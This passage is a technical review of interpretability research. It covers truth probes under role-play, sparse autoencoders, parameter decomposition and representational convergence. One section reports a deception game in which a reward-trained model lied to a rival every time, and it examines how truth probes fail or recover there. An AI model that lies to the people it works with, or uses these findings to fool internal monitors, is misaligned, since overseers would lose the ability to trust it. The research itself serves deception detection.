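| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

(The consciousness scores assume that the correct answer to whether the model has subjective experiences is "no".)

Replaying a scripted conversation that the model had not written had much the same effect as a live exchange. When the model took both sides of a scripted argument, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. After the chakras conversation, asking the model to review its replies, followed by a self-critical answer, partly reversed the shift, but the margin did not rise above zero. Science fiction had much less effect. A story about a civilisation inside the sun barely changed the margin, and one about a conscious language model changed it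 somewhat more. The margin also reversed in the 12-billion-weight Gemma but changed little in the 4-billion-weight one.

Lampinen and colleagues attribute the changes to role-play rather than to a change in what the model knows. The rapid swings in the argument fit this view. However, the study covers only a few conversations. It also measured activations after the answer had appeared, so it does not show that these representations caused the model's answers.

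### Three interpretations and what they predict

The simplest interpretation is that the model has no stable representation of truth, only local patterns that happen to match truth in ordinary text. Another is that it keeps stable knowledge and separately represents what the current text treats as true. A third is that the information persists while the direction that carries it moves. All three allow an old probe to fail in a new context, but they differ on other tests:

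| Interpretation | Probe refitted in the new context | One probe fitted to both contexts | Intervention carried over from the old context |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stable representation | Fails on held-out items | Fails | Has no consistent effect |
| Stable knowledge and a separate record of what the text treats as true | Works | Works, including in a third context | Keeps its meaning if the direction represents only one of the two |
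| Moving direction | Works, with a different direction | May work, but fails in a third context | Weak or wrong, while a refitted direction works |

Refitting the probe only on the new context cannot distinguish between the last two interpretations. If the old probe ranks nearly every statement the wrong way round, reversing its sign gives an accurate probe, whatever feature the old one detected. A probe fitted to both contexts can also be accurate in both by adding two narrow directions together, as with truth probes trained on several domains, which is why the third context matters.

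The results on general science questions in the conversations count against one version of the third interpretation, in which the whole truth direction turned. In that case the old probe should have failed on those questions too, but it failed only on statements that the conversation had made part of the model's role. The researchers fitted their probes to general questions, so the experiment does not show whether the true answers about chakras were still readable along some other direction.

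### Probes refitted in the new context

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, ran a more direct test using a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit to report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A version of Gemma-2-9B trained with rewards lied to the rival every time. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted to ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival prompts, an almost perfect reversal. A probe fitted to both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations.

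With an ally, the true bit and the required answer are identical, so the probe's training data doesn't determine which of them it should read. With a rival they are opposites, so a probe that reads the required answer would be expected to score near zero, and such a score doesn't mean that the truth has disappeared. This rules out the first interpretation for the game and fits the second. However, the prompt states the bit, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. The probe fitted to both contexts also had about twice as many examples.

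In a harder version, the model had to compute the bit by comparing two quantities. The instructed Gemma-2-9B played this version less reliably, but a probe fitted to both contexts was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that the model had computed the bit. Probes fitted to some wordings of this task reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on others. On another version of Gemma-2-9B, however, probes fitted to the game that stated the bit fell as low as 0.282 on the computed bit, while refitted probes reached 1.000. As the third interpretation predicts, information about the bit was available in both tasks, but no single direction had been shown to carry it in both.

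Refitting a probe can also make a representation appear to change. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and fitted a new probe to the ally prompts for each wording. These probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival prompts. A single probe, fitted once and left unchanged, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same prompts, so most of the apparent change came from refitting the probes rather than from the model. For one wording, the refitted and unchanged probes were both perfect on held-out ally prompts, but on the same rival prompts the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged probe scored 0.986.

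Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested less artificial roles in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They prompted Llama-3.3-70B to play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and scored false claims that each character would have believed, such as that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light. When asked who it was, the prompted model always answered as the character. The claims scored higher than similar falsehoods that the character would have rejected, but their scores shifted little towards truth overall. Even after fine-tuning on a character's answers, the falsehoods that the character would have believed rose by only 0.05 on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. This suggests that the model tracks the character's beliefs while keeping its own knowledge largely intact.

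The result seems to conflict with the reversals in Gemma. One possible reason is that Sturgeon and colleagues probed statements in the user's message, while Lampinen and colleagues probed the model's own "Yes" or "No", where the role's answer may be more prominent. But scoring the statements in the model's turn made little difference to the results for the historical characters, so differences between the models or the conversations may matter more.

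*How Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) tested, in four models, how a relevant passage changes the direction between the representations of true and false responses. The directions with and without the passage were nearly perpendicular in early layers. The angle between them was much smaller in the middle layers but never reached zero. In three of the models, it grew again in later layers when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training.

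This shows that context affects the geometry, but not that a general truth direction rotates. Adarsh and colleagues computed an angle for each statement separately and then averaged the angles, so the average includes changes specific to single statements. Their vectors came from instructions to support or refute a statement, so they may reflect the instruction as well as the statement's truth. Irrelevant text also changed the angle, sometimes more than the relevant passage did. The changes may still follow a pattern. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found that context moves each concept differently, but that these differences are related to properties such as how concrete a word is.

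### Interventions carried between contexts

Fewer experiments have tested the last column of the table. Lampinen and colleagues found that editing Gemma's representations along one direction made it more likely to answer "Yes" with no preceding conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same edit made "No" more likely, while after the consciousness conversation it had roughly its original effect. An edit's effect can therefore reverse without any change in the weights. But the direction represented the answer Gemma was about to give, not truth, so the reversal does not show which interpretation of the truth probes is right.

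Jayabahu's interventions provide little evidence that the model uses the stable direction. In the reward-trained Gemma, adding the direction fitted to both contexts turned at most 2 of 1,000 lies into truthful answers. In a version that lied because of instructions, adding this direction changed behaviour less than adding the one fitted only to allies, although it was the better probe. The edits also pushed every activation the same way, so even a large effect might have been a bias towards answering 0 or 1.

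To separate the second and third interpretations, researchers would need to fit a direction to several contexts, using facts that the prompt does not state, and then edit the model's activations along that direction in a context they had left out. In an opposite-day prompt, for example, an edit that makes a false statement look true should push the model towards calling it false if the direction represents knowledge, and towards calling it true if the direction represents the expected answer. If this edit had no effect but an edit along a direction refitted to the new context worked, the model probably encodes the information in a different direction there.

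## Whether the features found depend on the data used to find them

Researchers use probes to look for a property they have already chosen, such as truth or latitude. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) let them search for a model's features without choosing them first. The data used in the search then has more influence, because the data and the method together determine what counts as a feature.

### Features of the activations and features of the model

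Chughtai and Bushnaq, who think that a model has a true set of features, warned in 2025 that methods such as sparse autoencoders may not find it. They distinguish features of the activations, which give the shortest description of the activations at one layer, from features of the model, which are the units its own computations use. A diagram of the whole network, with lines joining the features that affect one another, would be simplest if it used the features of the model. The two sets can differ because activations also contain structure that comes from the data but that the model never uses.

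One example is a model that computes *x* + 2*y* from two inputs, *x* and *y*, where *y* happens to equal *x*² in all the data. The inputs (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) lie on a curve, and so do the activations they produce. A researcher studying the activations would find the curve, and an SAE might divide it into short segments with a dictionary entry for each. But the model has learned only to add *x* to twice *y*. It turns (2, 4) into 10, and it turns (2, 5), which is not on the curve, into 12. If the data used to find the features covered the whole plane, the curve would disappear, although the model's weights would be the same.

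In another example, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles by adding a vector for the colour (**b** or **r**) to a vector for the shape (**s** or **c**). Later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four dictionary entries could learn **b**, **r**, **s** and **c**, the features the model uses, but it would then need two entries to describe a blue square. If it instead learned the four sums, such as **b** + **s**, it would need only one. Both dictionaries reproduce the activations exactly, but training rewards an SAE for using few entries at a time, so it learns the sums.

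The size of an SAE's dictionary also affects which features it learns. With ten colours and ten shapes, it takes 20 entries to represent each colour and shape separately and 100 to represent every combination, so only a large SAE could learn every combination. If the data contained only blue squares and red circles, no method that used only the model's activations on that data could separate colour from shape.

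Some researchers consider this a minor problem because someone who knows that a model represents red squares and red circles also knows that it represents red things, and people may find the combined features just as easy to understand. But the same argument could be used to defend interpreting individual neurons, since every direction in activation space is a combination of neurons. The purpose of the method is to find which combinations the model uses.

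### Whether a network can be explained without its data

Chughtai and Bushnaq assume that the true features exist regardless of what data a researcher uses to look for them. The opposing view is that a network can be explained only in combination with a distribution of data.

One argument that the features found depend on the data comes from superposition, which works only if few of the overlapping features are active at a time. The data determine which features occur together, and the same weights can carry out different computations depending on which features are active. An explanation of the network would then be a short description of what it does across a dataset, listing the parts that each input activates.

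Critics of this proposal object that "part", "active" and "short" have no agreed definitions. If every input had its own part, each could be described with only one, but this would explain nothing. Defenders reply that the list of parts would then grow with the dataset, whereas a good explanation would describe most new inputs as combinations of parts already on the list.

Another argument is that someone could know every weight of a classifier that separates group A from group B and still not know whether it is safe to use. That depends on what A and B stand for, since the same weights might be harmless for one task and dangerous for another.

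The argument about meaning shows that researchers need data to *name* a feature, but the feature could still be a fixed part of the network. The argument from superposition suggests that even how the network divides into parts may depend on the data.

### One neuron with several apparent meanings

The name researchers give a neuron can depend on the dataset they use to examine it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT and looked at which ones most strongly activated particular neurons in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events. In those from online novels, characters took things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat.

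Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether a set contained top sentences or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the random sets. But both also found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, so a clear pattern was not evidence that a neuron had a special role. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

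Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of this to how BERT's activations are arranged. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the sentences furthest along a direction in one dataset have little in common with those furthest along the same direction in another.

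The researchers also tested whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single collection, roughly a quarter of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 5.9% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages, though that is about twice the share expected if the trends in the two collections were unrelated. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish global directions, which keep their meaning everywhere, from dataset-level directions, which have meaning only in the region that one dataset occupies.

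These results show that a description of the neuron based on one collection of sentences may be wrong for another. They do not show that BERT's features change with the data, because the neuron's response to any given sentence was the same throughout. Looking only at the top ten sentences makes such an error more likely, because a neuron's strongest activations in one collection may be weak compared with those in another.

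### The same model examined with web text and with chats

The units that SAEs find also depend on the data, although SAEs are meant to find better units than neurons. In 2024 Kissane and colleagues trained two SAEs on the same layer of a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. Both had 32,768 dictionary entries and were trained on 400 million tokens, but one used web text and the other used conversations with chatbots.

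To compare the chat SAE with the web SAE, the researchers used a direction they could compute without an SAE, the difference-of-means direction between harmful and harmless requests. They then tried to rebuild this direction from each SAE's dictionary entries. A single entry from the chat SAE did better than 32 entries from the web SAE.

This gap barely showed up in general measures of quality. On chats, the chat SAE explained 81% of the variance in the activations and the web SAE explained 75%. On web text, the chat SAE explained 74% and the web SAE explained 81%. An SAE can therefore reproduce most of the activations and still have no good feature for a particular concept.

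Kissane and colleagues also found that an SAE trained on the base model's activations on chat data recovered the direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations on web text. The choice of data therefore mattered more for recovering the direction than the choice between the base and chat models.

The likely reason is that harmful requests are rare in web text, so an SAE with a limited dictionary gains little by using an entry for them. The gap is therefore compatible with the model having a true set of features. The same cause could help explain why the SAE features for answerability that worked best on one dataset often failed on others. A much larger dictionary trained on varied data might remove the problem, but Kissane and colleagues did not test this. They also trained only one SAE per dataset, so chance could account for some of the difference.

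### Different features from the same data

The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds depend heavily on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

An SAE's features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. Each feature has one vector that detects it and another that adds it to the reconstruction. They counted a feature as shared if matching on each vector gave the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

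By this standard, two SAEs with 32,768 entries shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, a small language model. Two with 131,000 entries shared only 30% on Llama 3 8B. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these unshared features had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

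The overlap between the features of different SAEs rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries. The overlap was lower for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each input than for those that penalise the total size of the coefficients. Earlier studies of GPT-2, which used smaller SAEs of the second type, had found that more than 90% of features were shared.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE divides activation space in a useful way but does not give a complete list of the features a model uses. This result is evidence against using SAEs to find a true set of features, but it is weaker evidence that no such set exists, because several dictionaries can describe the same activations well and training may reach any of them. The similarity cutoff of 0.7 also treats two features with a similarity of 0.69 as unshared, even though they may represent nearly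 the same thing.

### Meaningful features in random networks

If SAE features belong to the model rather than the data, a model that has learned nothing should have few meaningful ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. For each feature in a sample from each SAE, a language model wrote a description based on text that activated the feature, then used it to judge whether marked tokens in new examples also activated the feature.

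On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores were near chance only for a control that gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared. Smaller models showed a clearer gap between the trained and random versions.

The features probably come from the text. Words and topics are already sparse, since each appears in only a few places, and a random network may pass this structure on to its activations. An SAE can then find an entry that responds to one word and is easy to describe. Similarly, the curve in Chughtai and Bushnaq's example was in the activations only because it was in the data.

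However, the trained and random models' features differed in complexity. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if the features there were more abstract, whereas features in the random models' later layers still responded to one or a few tokens. The results show that a high average interpretability score is not evidence that a model learned its features, but given this difference in complexity, they do not show that the features of trained models are artefacts.

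### A dictionary that still fits after further training

Other evidence suggests that features are more stable. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using general text. They then tested the SAEs on the chat versions, whose weights differ because of further training. The share of variance left unexplained rose by about 5% when the text changed from general text to chats, and by another 2% to 3% when the model changed from base to chat. Compared with SAEs trained directly on the chat models, the loss was about 9%.

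The SAEs captured much of what was different about the chat model even on the tokens whose activations further training had changed most. For these tokens, 13% to 17% of the total, the activations of the base and chat versions had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The SAEs often represented them with different dictionary entries from those active in the base model. Galichin and colleagues infer that further training mostly changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones.

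This is good evidence that one dictionary can describe two related models, but weaker evidence that the dictionary contains the features the models use. Kissane and colleagues' web SAE also explained most of the variance on chats, yet it had no good entry for the direction they were looking for. Some similarity was also likely because the chat models began as copies of the base models.

### Using the weights to find the parts

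The weights contain information that the activations lack. Chughtai and Bushnaq imagine a layer of ten neurons that receives a number *x*, followed by a set of weights that combines the ten activations into an approximation of *x*². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional activation space affects the output. The activations alone do not distinguish this direction from the others, but the weights that follow specify it exactly.

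The simplest proposal is to study the neurons themselves. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) argues, as a working hypothesis, that a network's own neurons are its understandable units, so researchers do not need a learned dictionary. He had previously found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image model. After later improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a related result for language models, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the loss by only 2.9%.

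If Cammarata is right, the architecture already determines the units, and the data used to examine the model affect only the names researchers give them. But this doesn't resolve the problem with BERT, where a neuron's name depended on which collection of sentences was used, and random directions seemed as meaningful as neurons.

Weights can also help name features. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces WeightLens, a method for describing the features of transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what a layer computes instead of the activations it receives. WeightLens compares the direction that a feature detects with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. The tokens that match unusually well become candidates for the feature's description, along with tokens that activate strongly connected features in earlier layers. WeightLens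 then runs each candidate through the model and keeps those that activate the feature.

WeightLens describes features without using a collection of text, but it works only for features that respond to particular tokens whatever the context. The transcoder also learned its features from data, so they still depend on data even if WeightLens describes them without it.

### Dividing the weights into components

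Parameter decomposition applies the same idea to the features themselves by dividing the weights instead of the activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, treat all of a network's weights as one long vector **θ** and try to write it as a sum of components,

**θ** ≈ **P**₁ + **P**₂ + … + **P**_C.

Each component should be one of the network's mechanisms. For example, one component might contain the fact that the sky is blue, even if the weights involved are in several layers. Removing that component should change the output only on inputs where the network uses that fact.

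Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, starts with arbitrary components and improves them by repeating these steps:

1. Run an input *x* through the original network and estimate from the gradients how much each component affects the output.
2. Add together only the *k* most important components, which gives a smaller set of weights **κ**(*x*).
3. Run the same input through the network with these weights and compare the two outputs.
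4. Adjust the components to reduce three errors.

The errors correspond to three requirements. *Faithfulness* means that the components add up to the original weights, and its error is the mean squared difference between **θ** and their sum. *Minimality* means that a few components are enough for any input. Its error is the difference between the outputs with **θ** and with **κ**(*x*). *Simplicity* means that each component in use involves few layers and has matrices of low rank, so that it reads from and writes to few directions. Rank is a whole number, which makes it hard to reduce gradually, so the method instead penalises

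Σ λ^*p*,

where the λs are the singular values of the matrices in the active components and *p* is between 0 and 1. The singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions, and a matrix of low rank has few that are not zero.

Braun and colleagues recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, including one that stored features in superposition. But each component was as large as the whole network, so the method needed a lot of computation, and it worked only for a narrow range of settings. The researcher also had to choose *k* in advance.

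Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix into parts of rank one,

*W* ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

A part detects one direction, **v**, and writes along another, **u**. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. The method trains small networks to predict each part's importance *g* for a given input, from 0 to 1, instead of choosing a fixed number of parts. It then multiplies the part by a random number between *g* and 1 and checks whether the output stays the same. A part with *g* = 1 stays intact, while one with *g* = 0 can be scaled anywhere from zero to full strength. Training pushes the values of *g* towards zero, so a part should keep a high value only if the output depends on it.

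### A decomposition of a small language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a third version, the first to decompose a whole language model, which had four layers and 67 million weights. This version tries random changes to the supposedly unimportant parts and also searches for the changes to them that damage the output most.

A method could invent a separate component for every training example, each of which reproduces the right output for that example alone. This lookup table would pass a test in which all the other components were switched off. Requiring the output to stay right when the other components are present at any strength rules out this false explanation, because those components would interfere with the output.

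Of the 38,912 available parts, about 10,000 were ever important, and an average of 205 were important at each token. Weakening the less important parts by random amounts raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.84, which the original model had reached after 27% of its training. The decomposition preserved much of the model's behaviour but missed some of what the model had learned.

The number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available varied from half to four times the original, while the number of transcoder features grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. A larger decomposition therefore did not split concepts into ever narrower ones, whereas a larger SAE for coloured shapes would.

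But the supposedly unimportant parts were not always safe to change. After 20 steps of searching for the most damaging combination of changes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the original and altered models (zero for identical predictions) was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Complete resistance to such changes may be too much to expect, because the search can add up tiny amounts of interference from many unused parts, but Bushnaq and colleagues think a better method could improve considerably on these results.

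### The data and chance still matter

All three methods depend on data to decide where to divide the weights. The original method estimates importance on training examples, and the later ones learn to predict importance from the activations those examples produce. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest running their method on a narrow dataset to save effort, but such a run would reveal only the parts relevant to that dataset.

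The best way to divide a weight matrix into parts can depend on the data. Suppose a matrix doubles one input, triples another, and sends the results to separate outputs. If the two inputs often occur separately, splitting the matrix into a doubling part and a tripling part makes sense, because many examples then need only one part. If the inputs always occur together, every example needs both parts, and counting the parts in use gives no reason to prefer this split to other ways of dividing the matrix in two.

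Decomposing the weights still has an advantage over training an SAE. An SAE trained on web text can lack a feature for a concept without any sign that it is missing. The parts of a weight decomposition, plus any remainder, must add up to the original weights, so the sum includes even mechanisms that the data never trigger, though the method may not separate them from other mechanisms or identify them as important.

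The methods still find different parts when run with different random seeds. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed their language model with different seeds and matched each part to the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for the directions the parts write along and 0.52 for the directions they detect, compared with 0.13 before training. Standard transcoders scored 0.81, but transcoders also trained to reproduce the model's final output scored 0.44.

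Bushnaq and Chughtai had argued that a model surely has a true set of features. In the 2026 work, Bushnaq and his colleagues are less certain. They think a network may have many equally faithful decompositions, just as neural networks can reach equally good solutions in many ways. If so, the weights would rule out some decompositions but leave more than one, and two researchers could use the same data, find different parts and both be right.

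Large AI companies have become less focused on finding a complete decomposition. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards solving specific problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand models fully by dividing them into interpretable components. But Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year, towards work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The shift was partly due to a growing need to investigate and detect misbehaviour in current models, so it is little evidence either way on whether a true set of features exists.

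## Whether separately trained models arrive at the same representations

Comparing separately trained models can help show whether a representation depends on one model's training data. Suppose two models learned from different texts, started from different random weights and have different architectures, yet both place Lisbon near Madrid and far from Osaka. The similarity probably comes from the real geography that both sets of texts describe. This evidence is weaker if the models are less independent, for example because their training texts share sources.

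### Measuring similarity

To compare two models, researchers run the same items through both and look at how each one arranges them. Comparing activation vectors directly wouldn't work, because the models may have different numbers of dimensions or hold the same arrangement of points in rotated form. Comparing the models feature by feature would be difficult, because even two sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations can produce different dictionaries.

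One common measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item, find its *k* nearest neighbours in each model, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by *k*. The score is the average over all items. In this invented example, *k* is 2 and each model places six items along a line:

| Item | Position, image model | Position, text model | Nearest two, image model | Nearest two, text model | Overlap |
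|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, horse | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | cat, horse | cat, horse | 1 |
| horse | 3 | 5 | dog, cat | bicycle, dog | 0.5 |
| bicycle | 10 | 7 | car, bus | horse, car | 0.5 |
| car | 12 | 10 | bus, bicycle | bus, bicycle | 1 |
| bus | 13 | 11 | car, bicycle | car, bicycle | 1 |

The text model puts the horse near the bicycle, perhaps because people ride both. The score is 5/6, or 0.83. Two unrelated arrangements of *n* items would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, which is 0.4 here.

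Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses the distances as well. It subtracts the average vector from each model's activations and tabulates the dot products between all pairs of items, giving tables *K* and *L*. Then

CKA = ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ / (‖*K*‖ ‖*L*‖),

where ⟨*K*, *L*⟩ multiplies the tables entry by entry and adds up the results, and ‖*K*‖ is the square root of ⟨*K*, *K*⟩. Identical arrangements score 1, even if one is rotated or enlarged. The example scores 0.94. If the image model placed the three vehicles another 1,000 units away from the animals, the neighbour overlap would stay at 0.83, but CKA would fall to 0.78.

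### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues that networks trained on different data, and even on different media, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name compares text and images to the shadows in Plato's cave, which are all that the prisoners see of real things.

Some of the evidence comes from model stitching, in which researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a small trained layer. Two image models joined this way still performed well, although one was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and the other on Places-365, a collection of pictures of scenes.

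Huh and colleagues also compared 78 vision models by neighbour overlap. Models that did well on many tasks were similar to one another, while weak models varied more. They then ran pictures from Wikipedia through vision models and the captions through language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16, and they leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

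They propose three causes. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so general-purpose training narrows the options. Second, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. Third, networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger networks do so more strongly. The first cause clearly involves the world, because the tasks are about the world, whereas the third concerns only how networks learn.

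They also give a proof for an idealised world of separate events. Some training methods teach a model to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. With enough data, the dot product of the vectors for *a* and *b* approaches, up to a constant,

log [ *P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*)) ],

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. If each has a probability of 0.1 and the pair has a probability of 0.05, the value is log 5, or about 1.6. Now suppose every event has exactly one caption and one image, and no two events share either. The probabilities are then the same for captions as for images, so a model of either should arrive at the same dot products. As a partial check, Huh and colleagues computed an arrangement of colours from which pixels occur together in photographs, and it resembled the arrangement in language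 models.

Real captions do not correspond one-to-one with images. For example, a sentence cannot convey everything about a solar eclipse, and a photograph cannot convey a belief in free speech. Huh and colleagues accept this. They expect the amount of information two media share to limit how similar models trained on them can become.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a different objection. It accepts that models are alike but points out that representations cannot converge on a probability distribution over events, because a distribution is not a representation. The objection seems right about the slogan, but the dot products in the proof define a particular arrangement of representations that models could approach. It is unsettled whether real models approach that arrangement, and *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) finds no consensus on what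 models would converge on.

### Natural abstractions

Wentworth (2021), in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, had made a related prediction based on the structure of the world. Most details of a physical system have no effect far away. Someone crossing the road needs to know a car's position and speed, but not how its molecules are vibrating. The hypothesis is that most systems have such short summaries, that a wide range of minds and machines learn to use them, and that they match the concepts people use.

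This gives a more specific reason than the platonic hypothesis why models should agree, but it also allows them to differ more, since each may use only some of the summaries. In a later post, *The Pragmascope Idea*, Wentworth imagines an instrument that would take in a trained network and list its summaries. In the comments, he describes a rough test with two image-generating networks trained on the same data. When both networks produced nearly the same image, small internal changes could alter it in roughly the same ways in each.

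The test concerns outputs, and a commenter objects that networks with very different internals can behave alike on the data. The commenter also doubts that the hypothesis, if true, guarantees that networks hold information in a convenient format. Wentworth replies that his mathematics suggests a fairly convenient format, but that it is not yet clear how to connect this to the parts of a neural network. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no two networks had similar activations.

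### What survives better measurement

Raw similarity scores can rise with model size even when two models have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons. First, when vectors have many dimensions relative to the number of items, unrelated representations match partly by chance. CKA is especially sensitive to this, and some models in the original comparison had eight dimensions for every item. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, and two 40-layer models allow 1,600.

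Their correction shuffles the captions so that each image has the wrong one, then repeats the whole search for the best pair of layers. After many shuffles, they find the threshold *c* that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score *s* becomes (*s* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), or zero if it is below the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.40, a raw CKA of 0.50 becomes 0.17.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near one another, but not on the distances or the overall layout.

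In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think the important contrast is between relations and distances, not local and global structure. To compare global structure without comparing distances, they linked all the items in each model by the shortest possible network and counted the links that two models shared. This overlap also grew with model size after correction. When they gave less credit to shared links whose lengths differed, the scores fell steeply and the trend flattened for both neighbours and the global network.

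The evidence on distances is persuasive, but the global measure may partly reflect local structure. The shortest network always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, so the two measures overlap by construction. Their rank correlation was 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

Ten neighbours out of about a thousand items is also a fairly coarse standard. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) started from the original 1,024 Wikipedia items and searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. In a small collection, a picture of a car and its caption may both have the same other car as their nearest neighbour. Among millions of items, the picture's nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose, while the caption's is about a car of the same make. For one vision model and one language model, the share of neighbours in common fell from 13.5% with 1,024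 items to 0.8% with 15 million, which is still far above chance. Agreement stayed stable when the researchers counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of a fixed number.

Pairs of models trained on the same medium kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, although one pair was two sizes of the same language model. On ImageNet pictures with long captions, six language models from several families ordered the items within each category almost identically. Vision models also ordered them almost identically to one another, but the two kinds of model agreed much less with each other. Longer captions improved this agreement only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not fully explain the gap. The tendency for stronger language models to be closer to vision models has also weakened. Recent language models do better on tests of reasoning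 and knowledge than those in the original study, but they are no closer to vision models than the trend among the earlier models would predict.

The coarse structure that remains is still substantial. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, 2026) matched images with text without any known pairs. Phillip Isola, a co-author, also worked on the original hypothesis. The method divides each model's items into 30 clusters and looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the two layouts most alike. It then alternates between matching individual items and rotating one space to fit the other. On average, about 15% of the candidates were closer to an item than its true partner was, compared with 50% for random matching. For CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs, the figure is 0.06%.

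Sorting photographs into ten categories using the rotated image vectors also gave 47% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. The fitting used no labelled pairs, so the correspondence must come from the shapes of the two sets of vectors. This is good evidence that image and text models share a broad layout of categories, and the errors are consistent with Koepke and colleagues' view that the finer details differ.

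### Shared examples and shared tasks

Similarity between large language models is weak evidence that models arrive at the same representations independently, because many of them learned from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested how much shared data could matter by training pairs of small models with the same architecture and varying how many training examples each pair shared.

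For image classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, the line fitted to the results gives a CKA of 0.45 when two models share no training examples and 0.57 when they share all of them. For small language models trained on Shakespeare, CKA rose from 0.80 to 0.87. Sharing examples therefore made the models more similar, but most of the similarity was present without it. That similarity could still come from a shared corpus, because even models with no examples in common were trained on data from the same collection, such as the works of Shakespeare.

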